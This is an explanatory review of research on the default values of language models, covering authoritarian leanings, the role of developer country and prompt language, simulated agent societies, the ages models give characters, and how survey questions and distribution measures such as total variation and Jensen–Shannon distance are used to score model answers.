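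Neither of two possible explanations for the large gap fits the evidence well. One is that most writing requests offer little opening for authoritarian views, but when Einwiller and colleagues separated out 115 riskier requests, on topics such as corporal punishment and racism, the rates did not rise consistently. The other is that post-training teaches models to avoid such views in realistic tasks, but the base version of one model, Olmo 3, already had a low rate.

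Three of the 15 questionnaires measure things that researchers regard as causes of authoritarianism, such as the belief that the world is dangerous. If a model's answers agree with that belief, its authoritarian score rises, even though those answers don't concern obedience. Only the writing requests test a default, because they don't specify which opinion to express. Results on the fixed-answer questionnaires did not predict which models would do badly on the writing requests.

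Results for each component vary from test to test. Gemini 3 Flash gave an authoritarian answer to 1.3% of the aggression statements when it chose from fixed answers, but picked an aggressive action in 36.5% of the matching scenarios. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models not to voice aggression and that the scenarios fall outside that training. A firm response to a rule-breaker may also look more reasonable in a concrete case than as a general principle. In the writing tasks, submission was the most common component. It appeared in 7.5% of Grok's texts, while aggression appeared in 2.8% and conventionalism in 0.8%.

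All these rates describe models without special instructions. Companies that build products on these models can use the system prompt to push most of the models toward authoritarian answers.

### World leaders and role models

An earlier study, *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), looked more directly at regimes. It tested eight models in English and Mandarin, starting with the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes that later instruments have largely replaced. The models rated its 30 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

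In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1.89 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.03, while Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick came closer to 3. People in the 1950s averaged about 3.84. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, though the difference was statistically significant for only four. Llama averaged 3.86 in Mandarin, about the same as people in the 1950s, and was the one clear exception to the finding that models reject authoritarian attitudes.

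Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then asked the models about the leaders of 197 countries. They adapted 39 questions from opinion polls, such as whether the model approves of the leader's handling of the economy and whether the leader can get things done. Each answer x, from 1 to 4, became a score between −1 and +1:

score = (x − 2.5) ÷ 1.5

In English, the leaders of democracies scored on average 0.17 points higher than authoritarian leaders, compared with 0.11 points higher in Mandarin. The gap was smaller in Mandarin than in English for six models and slightly larger for Gemini and Grok.

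The smaller gap doesn't necessarily reflect weaker support for democracy in Mandarin. All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English, but six of them also rated democratic leaders higher, so part of the change is a rise in ratings for leaders in general. The questions also mix a leader's regime with a leader's competence. A model might say that an autocrat gets things done and also say that he should face an election.

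The study's final test comes closest to measuring a default, because the researchers asked for a role model of each of 222 nationalities without specifying whether the person should be a politician, a scientist or a footballer. In English, 38.0% of the names were political figures, and an LLM judge classified 35.9% of those as authoritarian, which is about 14% of all the role models. In Mandarin, the share was 19%. The names included Fidel Castro, Bashar al-Assad and Daniel Ortega.

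Some of this reflects who has held power. For countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2% of the political role models were authoritarian, and a country with a long line of autocrats has few other politicians to choose from. The models also seem to treat "role model" as meaning "important person". When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues added a definition that stressed helping others, the authoritarian share fell but did not disappear. Naming al-Assad to a schoolchild who asks for a Syrian role model is still bad advice, whether or not the answer reflects a bias against democracy.

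### Whether the developer's country matters

In *AuAu*, a model's country of origin did not predict its score. Russian models had both the lowest and the highest scores for free answers to the questionnaires, and the three models that stood out as more authoritarian overall came from the United States, the European Union and Russia. However, four of the 17 models are training stages of a single American model, which leaves 14 finished models, only two of them Chinese and two European. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect of origin.

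*Artificial Authority* (Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik, 2026) tested six models and reached the opposite conclusion. It combined a ten-item authoritarianism questionnaire, a scale of support for social hierarchy, the World Values Survey's questions on regimes, and questions about the importance of democratic institutions into one index. The index ranked the Polish and French models as the most democratic and the Chinese, Russian and Emirati models as the least. The results for the individual measures are more complicated. In this table, higher numbers are more democratic in every column.

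| Model (country) | Authoritarianism questionnaire | Questions on regimes | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM (Poland) | 80 | 10 | 100.0 |
| Le Chat (France) | 78 | 12 | 95.7 |
| ChatGPT (United States) | 74 | 14 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 64 | 12 | 33.0 |
| GigaChat (Russia) | 64 | 9.5 | 19.8 |
| JAIS (United Arab Emirates) | 52 | 14 | 0.0 |

The study calls its combined index "democratic orientation", but the ranking mostly follows deference to authority. JAIS comes last on the index but ties with ChatGPT for first place on the questions about regimes, while PLLuM comes first on the index but next to last on those questions. JAIS's score of 0 means only that it ranked lowest, because the index is scaled to give 0 to the lowest of the six models and 100 to the highest. All six scored 89 or 90 out of 90 on the importance of courts, elections and free speech.

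According to Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik, a 2025 study by Hakimov, Rohner and Boboshin found that ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's answers to questions about political regimes both supported democracy, but DeepSeek's were more accepting of a strong leader and less firmly opposed to military rule.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, a much larger study, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) also found that a model's origin matters. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, with prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". As with the writing requests in *AuAu*, the models weren't asked for an opinion at this stage. In a new conversation, the same model then read the description and rated how positive its writer was likely to be about the person.

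Models from Western countries were relatively favorable toward figures associated with human rights, equality and minorities. Buyl and colleagues also compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The American models were more favorable toward Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were generally more favorable toward Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The regional scores are relative because Buyl and colleagues subtracted the overall average for each topic. They can show that one group of models is more favorable toward a kind of politician than another group, but not that either group is favorable in absolute terms.

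*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' press freedom scores for 180 countries with the expert ratings in the World Press Freedom Index. All six models scored most countries lower than the experts did, from 71% of countries for DeepSeek to 97% for ChatGPT, although the study's summary gives the top of the range as 93%.

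The models underrated free countries the most. For every 10 extra points of press freedom, the shortfall grew by about 2.5 points. Loaiza and colleagues suspect that journalists in free countries publish a lot about the failings of their own press, while authoritarian governments suppress such reports, so the training text makes free countries look worse than they are. A simpler contributing factor could be that the models avoid the top of the scale, which would automatically lower the freest countries' scores the most.

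Five of the six models also rated their home country more favorably than their other ratings would predict. DeepSeek put China nearly 20 points above the index. All of these figures depend on a single index and might change if another organization's ratings were used.

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and part of the disagreement comes from the language of the prompts. *AuAu* questioned every model in English. Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik questioned each model in its home language, so their results can't separate the effect of the developer's country from that of the prompt language. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed that language alone can change the answers. Their English results also support *AuAu* on one point, since the two Chinese models preferred democratic leaders by 0.18 and 0.19 points, slightly more than GPT-4o did (0.15).

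Language can't be the whole explanation, because Buyl and colleagues still found regional differences after averaging over languages. But they asked about particular people, and Loaiza and colleagues asked about particular countries. DeepSeek's answers can favor China without supporting the view that people everywhere should obey their rulers. Most likely, a developer's country affects how a model treats that country's leaders, friends and critics, and has much less effect on the model's general attitude to authority. Running *AuAu* in Chinese, Russian and Arabic would be a good way to check this.

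### Bosses, villages and simulated towns

There is little evidence on which leadership style models default to. In the advice audit, answers about challenging a manager fell close to the midpoint between deference and independence. In research on teams of AI agents, the researchers usually choose the style. In *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026), for example, a "transactional" leader checks each agent's work and sends it back until it passes, while a "transformational" leader sets a shared goal and gives each agent a different direction to explore. Such experiments can show which style works, but not what kind of boss a model would invent for an office story.

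There is more evidence about who appears in model-written scenes. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models invent people for simulated group chats. Farm workers and people in elementary jobs such as cleaning make up 40.2% of the world's workers but at most 6.4% of the invented people. Managers make up 3.5% of the world's workers but 13.5% of the people Llama 4 invented, the highest share of any model. Managers also account for 13.6% of the job mentions in a large collection of books, so Llama 4 may have inherited that share. The chats were also more positive and repetitive than human ones. If the same habits carried over to the village story, the meeting about the well would have too many managers, hardly any farmers and little prolonged disagreement.

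Models may leave government out of fiction by default. The small-town stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected contain clichés about the national character, but they never mention the nation, and nobody in them tries to conquer or destroy another group. Researchers counting kings and parliaments in such stories would find few of either, so they would also need to report how often a story reveals any political order.

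Researchers can also study imagined political orders by letting models pick story elements from a list. *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 200 elements in random order. Some describe the political order of the setting, such as central authority, cooperative harmony, custom or rival factions. The models chose stylistic elements most often, 1.78 times as often as plot events, and chose settings 28% more often than events. The method could reveal a preferred political order, though a model might pick "central authority" only to use it as the story's villain.

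Agents in simulated societies act out a political order, but researchers usually supply much of that order. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a simulation modeled on the philosophy of Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people escape a violent state of nature by handing power to a ruler. The agents began in anarchy, made agreements and delegated enforcement to an authority. This outcome may not show a preference for order, because the setup was designed around Hobbes's theory and a model trained on text about Hobbes may be reproducing his account.

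In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery, propose rules and vote on them. Self-government raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few fish to feed everyone. The voting was part of the program, so the agents did not choose democracy over another form of government.

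Emergence World, a simulated town with a constitution and a police station, gives the agents more freedom. They can vote and make laws, but agents who break the laws face no penalty. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports outcomes ranging from stable government by discussion to the death of the whole population. All 10 agents in the Grok town died within four days. All 10 in the Gemini town survived, with conflict and vandalism toward the end, while everyone in the GPT-5-mini town died, with little violence. The models clearly behaved differently, but a town can collapse because its agents are bad at staying alive, regardless of their views on government.

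These experiments also rely mostly on Western theories. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) points out that simulations have rarely tested non-Western theories of how societies organize authority. A researcher who looks only for social contracts and majority votes may conclude that a village run by respected elders has no government.

### Zero as the ideal score

Einwiller and colleagues use zero as the reference point because, they reason, a non-authoritarian respondent would reject every authoritarian statement. By that standard, even a model that scores below random guessing (44.7% on the fixed-answer questionnaires) shows substantial authoritarianism. *The Ethics Engine* (2025) instead compared models with people. It gave GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok a standard authoritarianism questionnaire without any political role to play, and they scored roughly half as high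 as typical humans. A model can therefore be substantially authoritarian by the zero standard even if it is unusually liberal compared with people.

One argument for zero is that matching the public would be a strange goal. About 23% of Americans told pollsters that a strong leader without democratic checks is a good way to govern, but few people would want a model to recommend such a leader in 23% of its answers. Einwiller and colleagues also argue that authoritarianism conflicts with personal autonomy, pluralism and political participation, and that even subtle leanings toward it can make deference seem natural. *Testing the Authoritarian Bias of LLMs*, a post about the study of world leaders and role models, adds the practical reason that democracies are more likely to insist on transparency and accountability in governing technology, including AI.

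Support for democracy isn't confined to the West, either. In the World Values Survey, over 90% of Chinese respondents called a democratic system a good way to govern. Scholars caution that many of them may have one-party rule in mind, so the result is weaker evidence of support for democracy than the figure suggests, though it is still some evidence.

The case against zero is that it builds one culture's ideal into the measurement. The questionnaires come from Western social science, and several are German. Einwiller and colleagues acknowledge that the people who labeled their test data shared a Western standpoint and that others might judge differently. In one survey, 87% of young people in the Gulf states said stability mattered more than democracy. Buyl and colleagues go further and doubt that ideological neutrality is possible. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wanted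 competing views to confront each other openly, and they decline to label models neutral or biased.

The objection is stronger for some components than for others. Few cultures would defend harming people just because a ruler approves, so zero is a reasonable target for aggression. It is much less reasonable for conventionalism, because a model can then be penalized for taking a user's traditions seriously. For submission, whether zero is reasonable depends on whether the authority is a court, a doctor or a dictator.

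Conventionalism hardly matters for ordinary writing, since it appeared in under 1% of most models' texts. The dispute in such writing is mainly about submission and the rule that a text counts as authoritarian if it isn't critical enough. A user who requests a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics may be a student who needs criticism of the monarchy or a Saudi official who needs a statement the ministry could issue. The user's role isn't clear from the prompt, and a target of zero favors the student's needs over the official's.

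## Age: who is imagined and what is thought fitting

A model that writes about the village with the dry well also has to give each character an age. Suppose the chief is seventy and cautious, and the engineer who disagrees with him is thirty and has new ideas. The model has then given each age a role. If the engineer backs down because nobody there contradicts an elder, the story also contains a norm about how people of different ages should behave. Other age norms cover when people should leave home, marry and retire.

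Claims about ages, roles and norms each need their own evidence, because a model could write mostly about young people and still treat old people as the ones to obey. When a person's age is already stated, the abilities and roles a model attaches to it are stereotypes rather than defaults, as with families.

### The age of "a person"

The most detailed evidence on default ages comes from 594 short stories that Sojib and colleagues collected from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. For each of 22 everyday themes to do with money, careers, social life, civic life and technology, they requested a 500-word story "for an older adult", "for a younger adult" and "for a person". They ran each prompt three times on each model. Only the 198 stories "for a person" can reveal a default age, because the other prompts specify an age group.

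The researchers first compared the stories as wholes. Software called an embedding model turns each story into a long list of numbers, so that stories with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match, with 1 for lists that point in exactly the same direction. For each story "for a person", they calculated:

lean = similarity to the younger-adult stories − similarity to the older-adult stories

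Each story is compared only with stories by the same model on the same theme. In an invented example, one of Llama's stories about online banking has a similarity of 0.84 to Llama's younger-adult stories and 0.80 to its older-adult ones, so the story's lean is 0.84 − 0.80 = +0.04. If the other two stories have leans of +0.07 and +0.01, Llama's average lean for online banking is (0.04 + 0.07 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = +0.04. A positive lean means the stories are more similar to the younger-adult ones.

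The actual average lean was +0.043. Averaged over the models, 21 of the 22 themes leaned younger, and only current politics leaned older. Llama had the strongest lean (+0.060), followed by GPT-5 (+0.042) and Gemini (+0.029).

The direction of the lean is easier to interpret than its size. The older-adult stories are full of retirement and bereavement, so a story about a 45-year-old with an office job would probably count as "younger" too. Sojib and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read every story and give the protagonist's age. They didn't tell Claude which model had written the story or which age the prompt had named.

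| Story requested | Median age | Middle half of ages | Aged 40 to 59 | Story states the age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "for a younger adult" | 23 | 20–24 | 0% | 66% |
| "for a person" | 30 | 27–34 | 6% | 24% |
| "for an older adult" | 72 | 67–75 | 2% | 74% |

Only 15 of the 198 protagonists in the stories "for a person" were 60 or over, and another 6% were in their forties or fifties, so about 86% were under 40. Sojib and colleagues don't compare these shares with a census, but if ages were spread evenly from 20 to 79, a third of the protagonists would be between 40 and 59.

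Gemini produced all 15 of the older protagonists, who made up almost a quarter of its stories "for a person", while GPT-5 and Llama produced none. The median age also varied by theme, at 26 for employment, career growth and future savings and 38 for new technology, perhaps because a story about new technology needs a character who is unfamiliar with it.

Sojib and colleagues also worked out how far the default sits along the line from "younger" to "older":

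position = (median for "a person" − younger median) ÷ (older median − younger median)

Among the medians in the table, 30 is 14% of the way from 23 to 72. Calculating the position separately for each model and theme and then averaging gives 23%, and no theme reached the midpoint.

Using Claude to assign ages is a weakness, because its instructions required a number for every story, and it could have used its own default when a story gave no clues. As a check, the median among stories that state an age is also 30, but there are only about 48 of them. The choice of themes also matters, because career growth and professional networking suit people early in their working lives. A list that included hospital visits and grandchildren would probably have produced older protagonists.

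The prompt's wording is also ambiguous. A story "for an older adult" could mean a story for an older reader, and its protagonist need not be old. This probably has little effect on the median of 30, because "for a person" doesn't specify the reader's age, but it is more likely to affect the comparisons between older and younger protagonists.

A second study found a similar age. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent the person behind each one. The people they invented had average ages of 28 to 32. Answers about personality may hint at age, but GPT-4o had filled in the questionnaires while simulating a group with an average age of about 19, so any hints should have pointed to people about ten years younger.

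### Who helps and who decides

Sojib and colleagues found that the stories for older adults often included dead spouses, absent friends and long-established routines. Younger characters could be lonely too, but usually because they had just moved or were shy. Older characters were still capable. In one Gemini story, an automated logistics system fails and the protagonist, Arthur, points out that the roads still work. (Gemini gave that name to 64 of its 66 older protagonists.) His skill comes from long experience, while a young man in a similar job finds online tutorials and tries things out.

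Younger characters helped the protagonist in about 55% of the older-adult stories, and people of the protagonist's own age helped in only 8%. The gap was widest in GPT-5's stories, where younger people helped in 76% and peers in none. Some of this is expected, because most of the people a 72-year-old meets are younger. But the younger-adult stories had no similar gap, even though most of the people a 23-year-old meets are older. Older characters helped in 30% of those stories, and friends and colleagues of the same age helped in 26% to 32%, depending on the model.

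Receiving help didn't necessarily mean that somebody else solved the problem. Older protagonists solved the central problem themselves in 46% of their stories and younger ones in 57%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Almost all of the difference came from Llama's stories, where the figures were 33% for older protagonists and 64% for younger ones. The figure was 58% for both groups in Gemini's stories, and 47% and 48% in GPT-5's.

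Protagonists were most self-reliant in the stories "for a person", at 68%. This may be because naming an age group makes the story more like a lesson for that group, and lessons tend to include a teacher.

A more consistent difference lay in how people helped. In a Gemini story about automated systems, a daughter decides to renovate her father's longtime home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." This is an example of benevolent ageism, warm or protective treatment that assumes older people are less capable. The daughter isn't hostile and may be right about the risks, but she makes the decision about his home. Software that rates how positive a text sounds could easily give the scene a good score. In the younger-adult stories, helpers more often left the choice to the protagonist, as when an older mentor calls professional development "a map you redraw".

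Praise can carry the same assumption. One of Llama's stories praises Margaret for being eager for a new career "despite her age", which implies that such eagerness is unusual in a woman her age.

A story can also show overprotective relatives to criticize them. In GPT-5's version of the automated systems theme, a woman feels like "a guest in her own life", which sounds more like a protest than approval. Sojib and colleagues didn't count how often somebody else decides for an older character, or how often the story presents that person as right, so their examples show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. They also cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that models express less hostile ageism than people do but about as much benevolent ageism.

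### Old age as models picture it

The wording of the story prompts matters because models write differently for older readers. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write short messages about climate and energy for four age groups. Messages for young adults tended to be more assertive and progressive, while messages for people aged 65 and over more often stressed warmth, care and tradition. Some of the nostalgia in the older-adult stories may therefore reflect what a model treats as suitable reading for older people, as well as how it portrays them.

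None of this shows whether the picture of later life is wrong, which requires a comparison with real older people. Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison using photographs in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They told 17 models that can process images to rate 900 photographs as a young, middle-aged or older adult would. They then compared the answers with 822 people's ratings of the same photographs on a scale from 1 to 7.

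Sixteen of the 17 models rated the photographs as less pleasant on average when answering as an older adult than as a young one, though by less than a quarter of a point. The drop was larger, at 0.85 points, for 54 photographs that the collection marks as sensitive but that people generally found pleasant. Older participants rated these photographs 0.44 points higher than younger participants did.

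The models also resembled each other more than they resembled people. The photograph-by-photograph correlation in age differences averaged 0.43 between pairs of models, and 0.03 between models and human raters after adjusting for how pleasant each photograph was. The models seem to share a gloomy idea of old age that doesn't match how older people responded. Only 41 raters were 60 or over, so the size of the human difference is uncertain (the plausible range is 0.10 to 0.86), but the whole range is in the opposite direction from the models' difference.

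Some models also associate a formal style with adulthood. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether six models could match three handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The teenager had written the most formal and hesitant answer. DeepSeek V4 attributed it to one of the adults 90% of the time, and Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o did so 81% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so only 8% of the time, but when it had to estimate the age without a list of ages, it came close to 17 only 26% of the time. Lee chose texts that run against the stereotype, so these error rates don't apply to teenagers' writing in general.

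### Younger women and more experienced men

The age a model chooses can depend on the character's gender. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, October 2025) is the largest study of this. According to Dylan Walsh of the University of California, Berkeley, the researchers analyzed 1.4 million online images and videos, along with nine language models. Women appeared younger than men across 3,495 occupations and social roles, especially in prestigious and well-paid jobs. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work over the past decade.

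Makeup and photo filters can't explain the whole result, because the women were still younger in the pictures where the researchers could calculate true age from a date of birth and the date of the image. They found the same link between women and youth in billions of words of online text.

The researchers then had ChatGPT (gpt-4o-mini) write résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity and ethnicity. Walsh reports nearly 40,000 résumés, while Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025) reports more than 34,500. The women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men on average, had graduated more recently and had less work experience. This report counts the gap between men and women as a stereotype because the names indicated gender, but it counts the ages themselves as defaults.

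The 1.6-year gap, minor in a single résumé, mattered more when ChatGPT also scored the résumés, because it gave older men the highest ratings. According to Stanford University, it did so even when the men's and women's résumés had started from the same information. A user who had the model draft and then rank applications could therefore disadvantage a woman twice, through a shorter invented career and then through a lower score for it.

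Readers may also absorb such patterns. In an experiment with about 500 people, half searched Google Images for occupations and half, the comparison group, searched for unrelated things such as apples. People who had seen a woman doing a job guessed a lower average age for that job than the comparison group, and people who had seen a man guessed a higher one. The experiment used pictures, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of generated stories.

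### A young default and a preference for older workers

When models give an explicit opinion about age at work, they tend to favor older people slightly. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, presented ten models with two opposite claims: that organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and that they benefit more from hiring older workers than younger ones. Each model responded to each claim 30 times in each of 12 languages. An LLM judge classified the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). With the signs set so that a positive score favors older workers, the calculation is:

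lean toward older workers = (answer to the pro-older claim − answer to the pro-younger claim) ÷ 2

Nine of the ten models leaned toward older workers. The study's summary reports that all ten did, but in its results MiMo V2 Flash leaned very slightly the other way, by an amount that chance could explain. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Answer to "younger workers benefit organizations more" | Answer to "older workers benefit organizations more" | Lean toward older workers |
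|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.94 | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | +0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.92 | −0.43 | +0.25 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.05 | −0.82 | +0.12 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | −0.07 |

Of the ten models, only Llama 4 Maverick agreed on average that older workers are the better choice. The other nine rejected that claim (Gemini only narrowly), but most of them rejected the pro-younger claim more firmly, so they count as leaning toward older workers. Guey and colleagues instead write that most models endorsed the pro-older claim and that Llama rejected both, but their own averages contradict this. If GPT-5.2 had agreed with the pro-older claim at +0.91, its lean would have been (0.91 + 1.47) ÷ 2 = 1.19, but the study reports 0.28.

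A model can favor older workers when it rates claims about hiring and still write young characters by default. Gemini 3 Flash leaned toward older workers by 0.55 points, yet its protagonists in the stories "for a person" had a median age of 32.5. The hiring claims mention age outright and resemble the kind of discrimination that employment law prohibits, so training a model to avoid unfair statements would tend to make it disagree with them. A request for a story about employment doesn't mention age, so the model writes the kind of character it usually writes. Similarly, a manager may sincerely oppose age discrimination and still picture a 25-year-old on hearing the words "new employee".

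The preference may not extend to older women. The claims in *BiasLab* don't mention gender, and the ChatGPT ratings favored older men in particular.

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) found that, in a fill-in-the-blank test, small models usually preferred "older" names, those popular in the 1980s, to names popular in the 2010s. This compares people of around forty with children and teenagers, often in sentences about taxes or retirement savings, so it has little bearing on how models treat a 70-year-old.

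### The right age to marry, retire or be obeyed

There is much less evidence about age norms. *The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to World Values Survey questions with those of different age groups. The models' values were generally closer to those of younger people, especially in the United States, though this varied by topic. Stating an age in the prompt didn't reliably close the gap. The result is more than two years old, but it fits the finding, discussed under "Ways to change a default", that assistant models agree most with the youngest annotators (people who label or rate text).

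However, matching young people's values is different from having a norm about age. A model could answer questions about religion and politics like a 25-year-old and still write as if everyone should marry by thirty. The study of cultural and personal norms covered under "Whether a correction installs a different default" gives more direct evidence of an age norm, since older characters prompted more deference.

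The 594 stories contain hints about retirement. One contrasts a retirement plaque with the "Innovation Lead" award that Arthur wins, which makes his success striking only if readers expect a man his age to have stopped working. The models also treated "younger" as the start of adult life, with all but two of the younger protagonists under 30, and "older" mostly as 70 or more. These details suggest what the models treat as typical of each age, but not what age they would recommend for retiring or leaving home.

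Age norms also affect how researchers measure age. Sojib and colleagues told Claude to infer age from career stage, family, retirement and school when a story didn't state it. These clues depend on assumptions about when people reach each stage of life. An unmarried man who lives with his parents might seem about 22 to a coder from a country where people leave home early, and 35 to one from a country where they stay until marriage. This problem was limited in the original study because the settings were mostly Anglo-American, but it would be more serious for stories set in India or Egypt.

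These studies offer very little on age norms outside Western settings. Sojib and colleagues prompted only in English. The models that Amidei and colleagues tested mostly invented people who lived in large American cities. The hiring test has the widest reach, with 12 languages including Arabic, Bengali and Chinese, and the average lean favored older workers in all of them. But a claim about what benefits organizations doesn't capture local expectations about elders, since a society can expect children to obey their grandparents and also expect those grandparents to retire at 55.

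Jeripity Venkata's advice audit and Rinki and colleagues' South Asian study come close to the subject, but neither varied anyone's age.

Marriage would be a practical place to start. Researchers could ask a model for stories about a wedding in Lagos, Seoul or Stockholm without specifying the couple's ages, then compare the ages it gives with official records of when people marry there. Deference to elders is harder to check because there are no official records of it. The World Values Survey question about caring for one's parents is the closest of the items mentioned so far, but people can accept a duty to look after their parents without accepting a duty to obey them.

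## Measuring defaults with survey questions

Many studies of language models' cultural values ask models questions from opinion surveys and use the human answers as a reference distribution. For decades, pollsters have asked people about divorce, obedience and the duty to care for parents, and researchers can easily put the same questions to a model.

The wording of a survey question determines what it measures. "How justifiable is divorce?" asks for the model's own answer without specifying whose morals apply, so the answer reveals a default. "Answer as an Indian person would" is cultural prompting, which tests whether the model can adapt. "What average rating would people in India give?" asks for a prediction, which tests what the model knows about other people's opinions.

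### From a question to a score

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, ran one of the broader studies of this kind, and their procedure shows the usual steps. They chose 63 questions, 24 from a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede and 39 from the World Values Survey. They prepared the questions in 11 languages, each paired with one country, and had native speakers check the translations. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both from 2024), then answered each question in four versions:

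- in the local language, with no perspective stated
- in the local language, "from the perspective of a human"
- in the local language, from the perspective of a person from that country
- in English, from the perspective of a person from that country

Each version ran 12 times, at temperatures of 0 and 1, for a total of 332,640 replies (10 models × 4 versions × 11 countries × 63 questions × 12 runs).

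To make the replies easier to turn into numbers, the prompts told the models to write only "my answer is X". Software extracted the number where it could, and the researchers coded the rest by hand. About 93.5% of the replies contained a usable answer, but GPT-4 gave one only 55% of the time when the prompt stated no perspective. Some researchers instead use the probability the model assigns to each option. This gives a whole distribution at once, but in some models the most probable option differs from the written answer more than half the time, according to earlier work cited by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn.

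When the prompt stated no perspective, the models also switched between answering as a person and as a machine. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time very important and sometimes not at all important, explaining in the latter case that an AI doesn't need it. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn therefore excluded this version from their analysis of values. Of the remaining versions, the one that asks for "a human" is closest to a bare prompt.

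The questions used different scales, so the researchers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, much as the advice audit converted survey averages to its scale from 1 to 5. In the last step, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn correlated a model's average answers to 23 World Values Survey questions with the average answers of people in a country. A correlation near 1 means that the model's answers rise and fall from question to question as the country's do, while a correlation near 0 means that there is little or no such pattern.

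### Where the questions come from

Most of the single questions come from the World Values Survey, whose answers also underlie the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map places each country on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, which put personal freedom and tolerance first. In 2024, Tao and colleagues used ten of the survey's questions to compare five GPT models with countries. They told each model, in English, that it was an average human being, with or without naming a country. With no country named, the answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country usually improved the match with that country for models newer than GPT-3.5, but sometimes made it worse. Because the map shows each country or model as a single point,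 it can't show how much a country's people or a model's answers vary.

Hofstede's questionnaire grew out of a survey of employees at a large international company, and its main use is still in management. It turns 24 questions into scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and "power distance" (acceptance of unequal power). The 2013 version of the questionnaire calculates individualism like this:

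individualism = 35 × (job security − personal time) + 35 × (job that family and friends respect − interesting work) + constant

Each term is a group's average rating from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little importance). A group that cares more about personal time than about job security therefore gets a higher score. Because researchers can't determine the constant from the published country scores, they can compare how models and countries rank but not their absolute scores.

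GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic released in 2023, combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. It compares the full distribution of answers instead of averages. An early Anthropic model answered most like people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. When the prompt named another country, the model's answers moved toward those of people there, though they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions didn't reliably have the same effect. The models in both early studies are now several generations old.

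### The same average, a different spread

In a hypothetical survey, people in one country rate the statement "adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents", and two models each rate it 100 times.

| Answer | Country | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (agree strongly) | 30% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| 3 (neither) | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 15% |
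| 5 (disagree strongly) | 30% | 0% | 35% |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The country is deeply divided. Model B reproduces that division almost exactly, while Model A nearly always gives an answer that only one person in ten would choose. Model A still scores better on the difference between averages, because its average matches the country's exactly and Model B's is off by 0.2.

Measures that compare whole distributions reverse the verdict. The simplest is the total variation distance:

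total variation = ½ × the sum of |country's share − model's share| over all options

For Model A this is ½ × (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.30) = 0.80, so four-fifths of its answers would have to change to match the country's. For Model B it is 0.05.

GlobalOpinionQA uses a relative of this measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance. It compares the country's share p and the model's share q of each option with their midpoint, m = (p + q) ÷ 2:

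distance = √(½ × sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q ÷ m))

It also runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Model A scores 0.78 and Model B 0.06.

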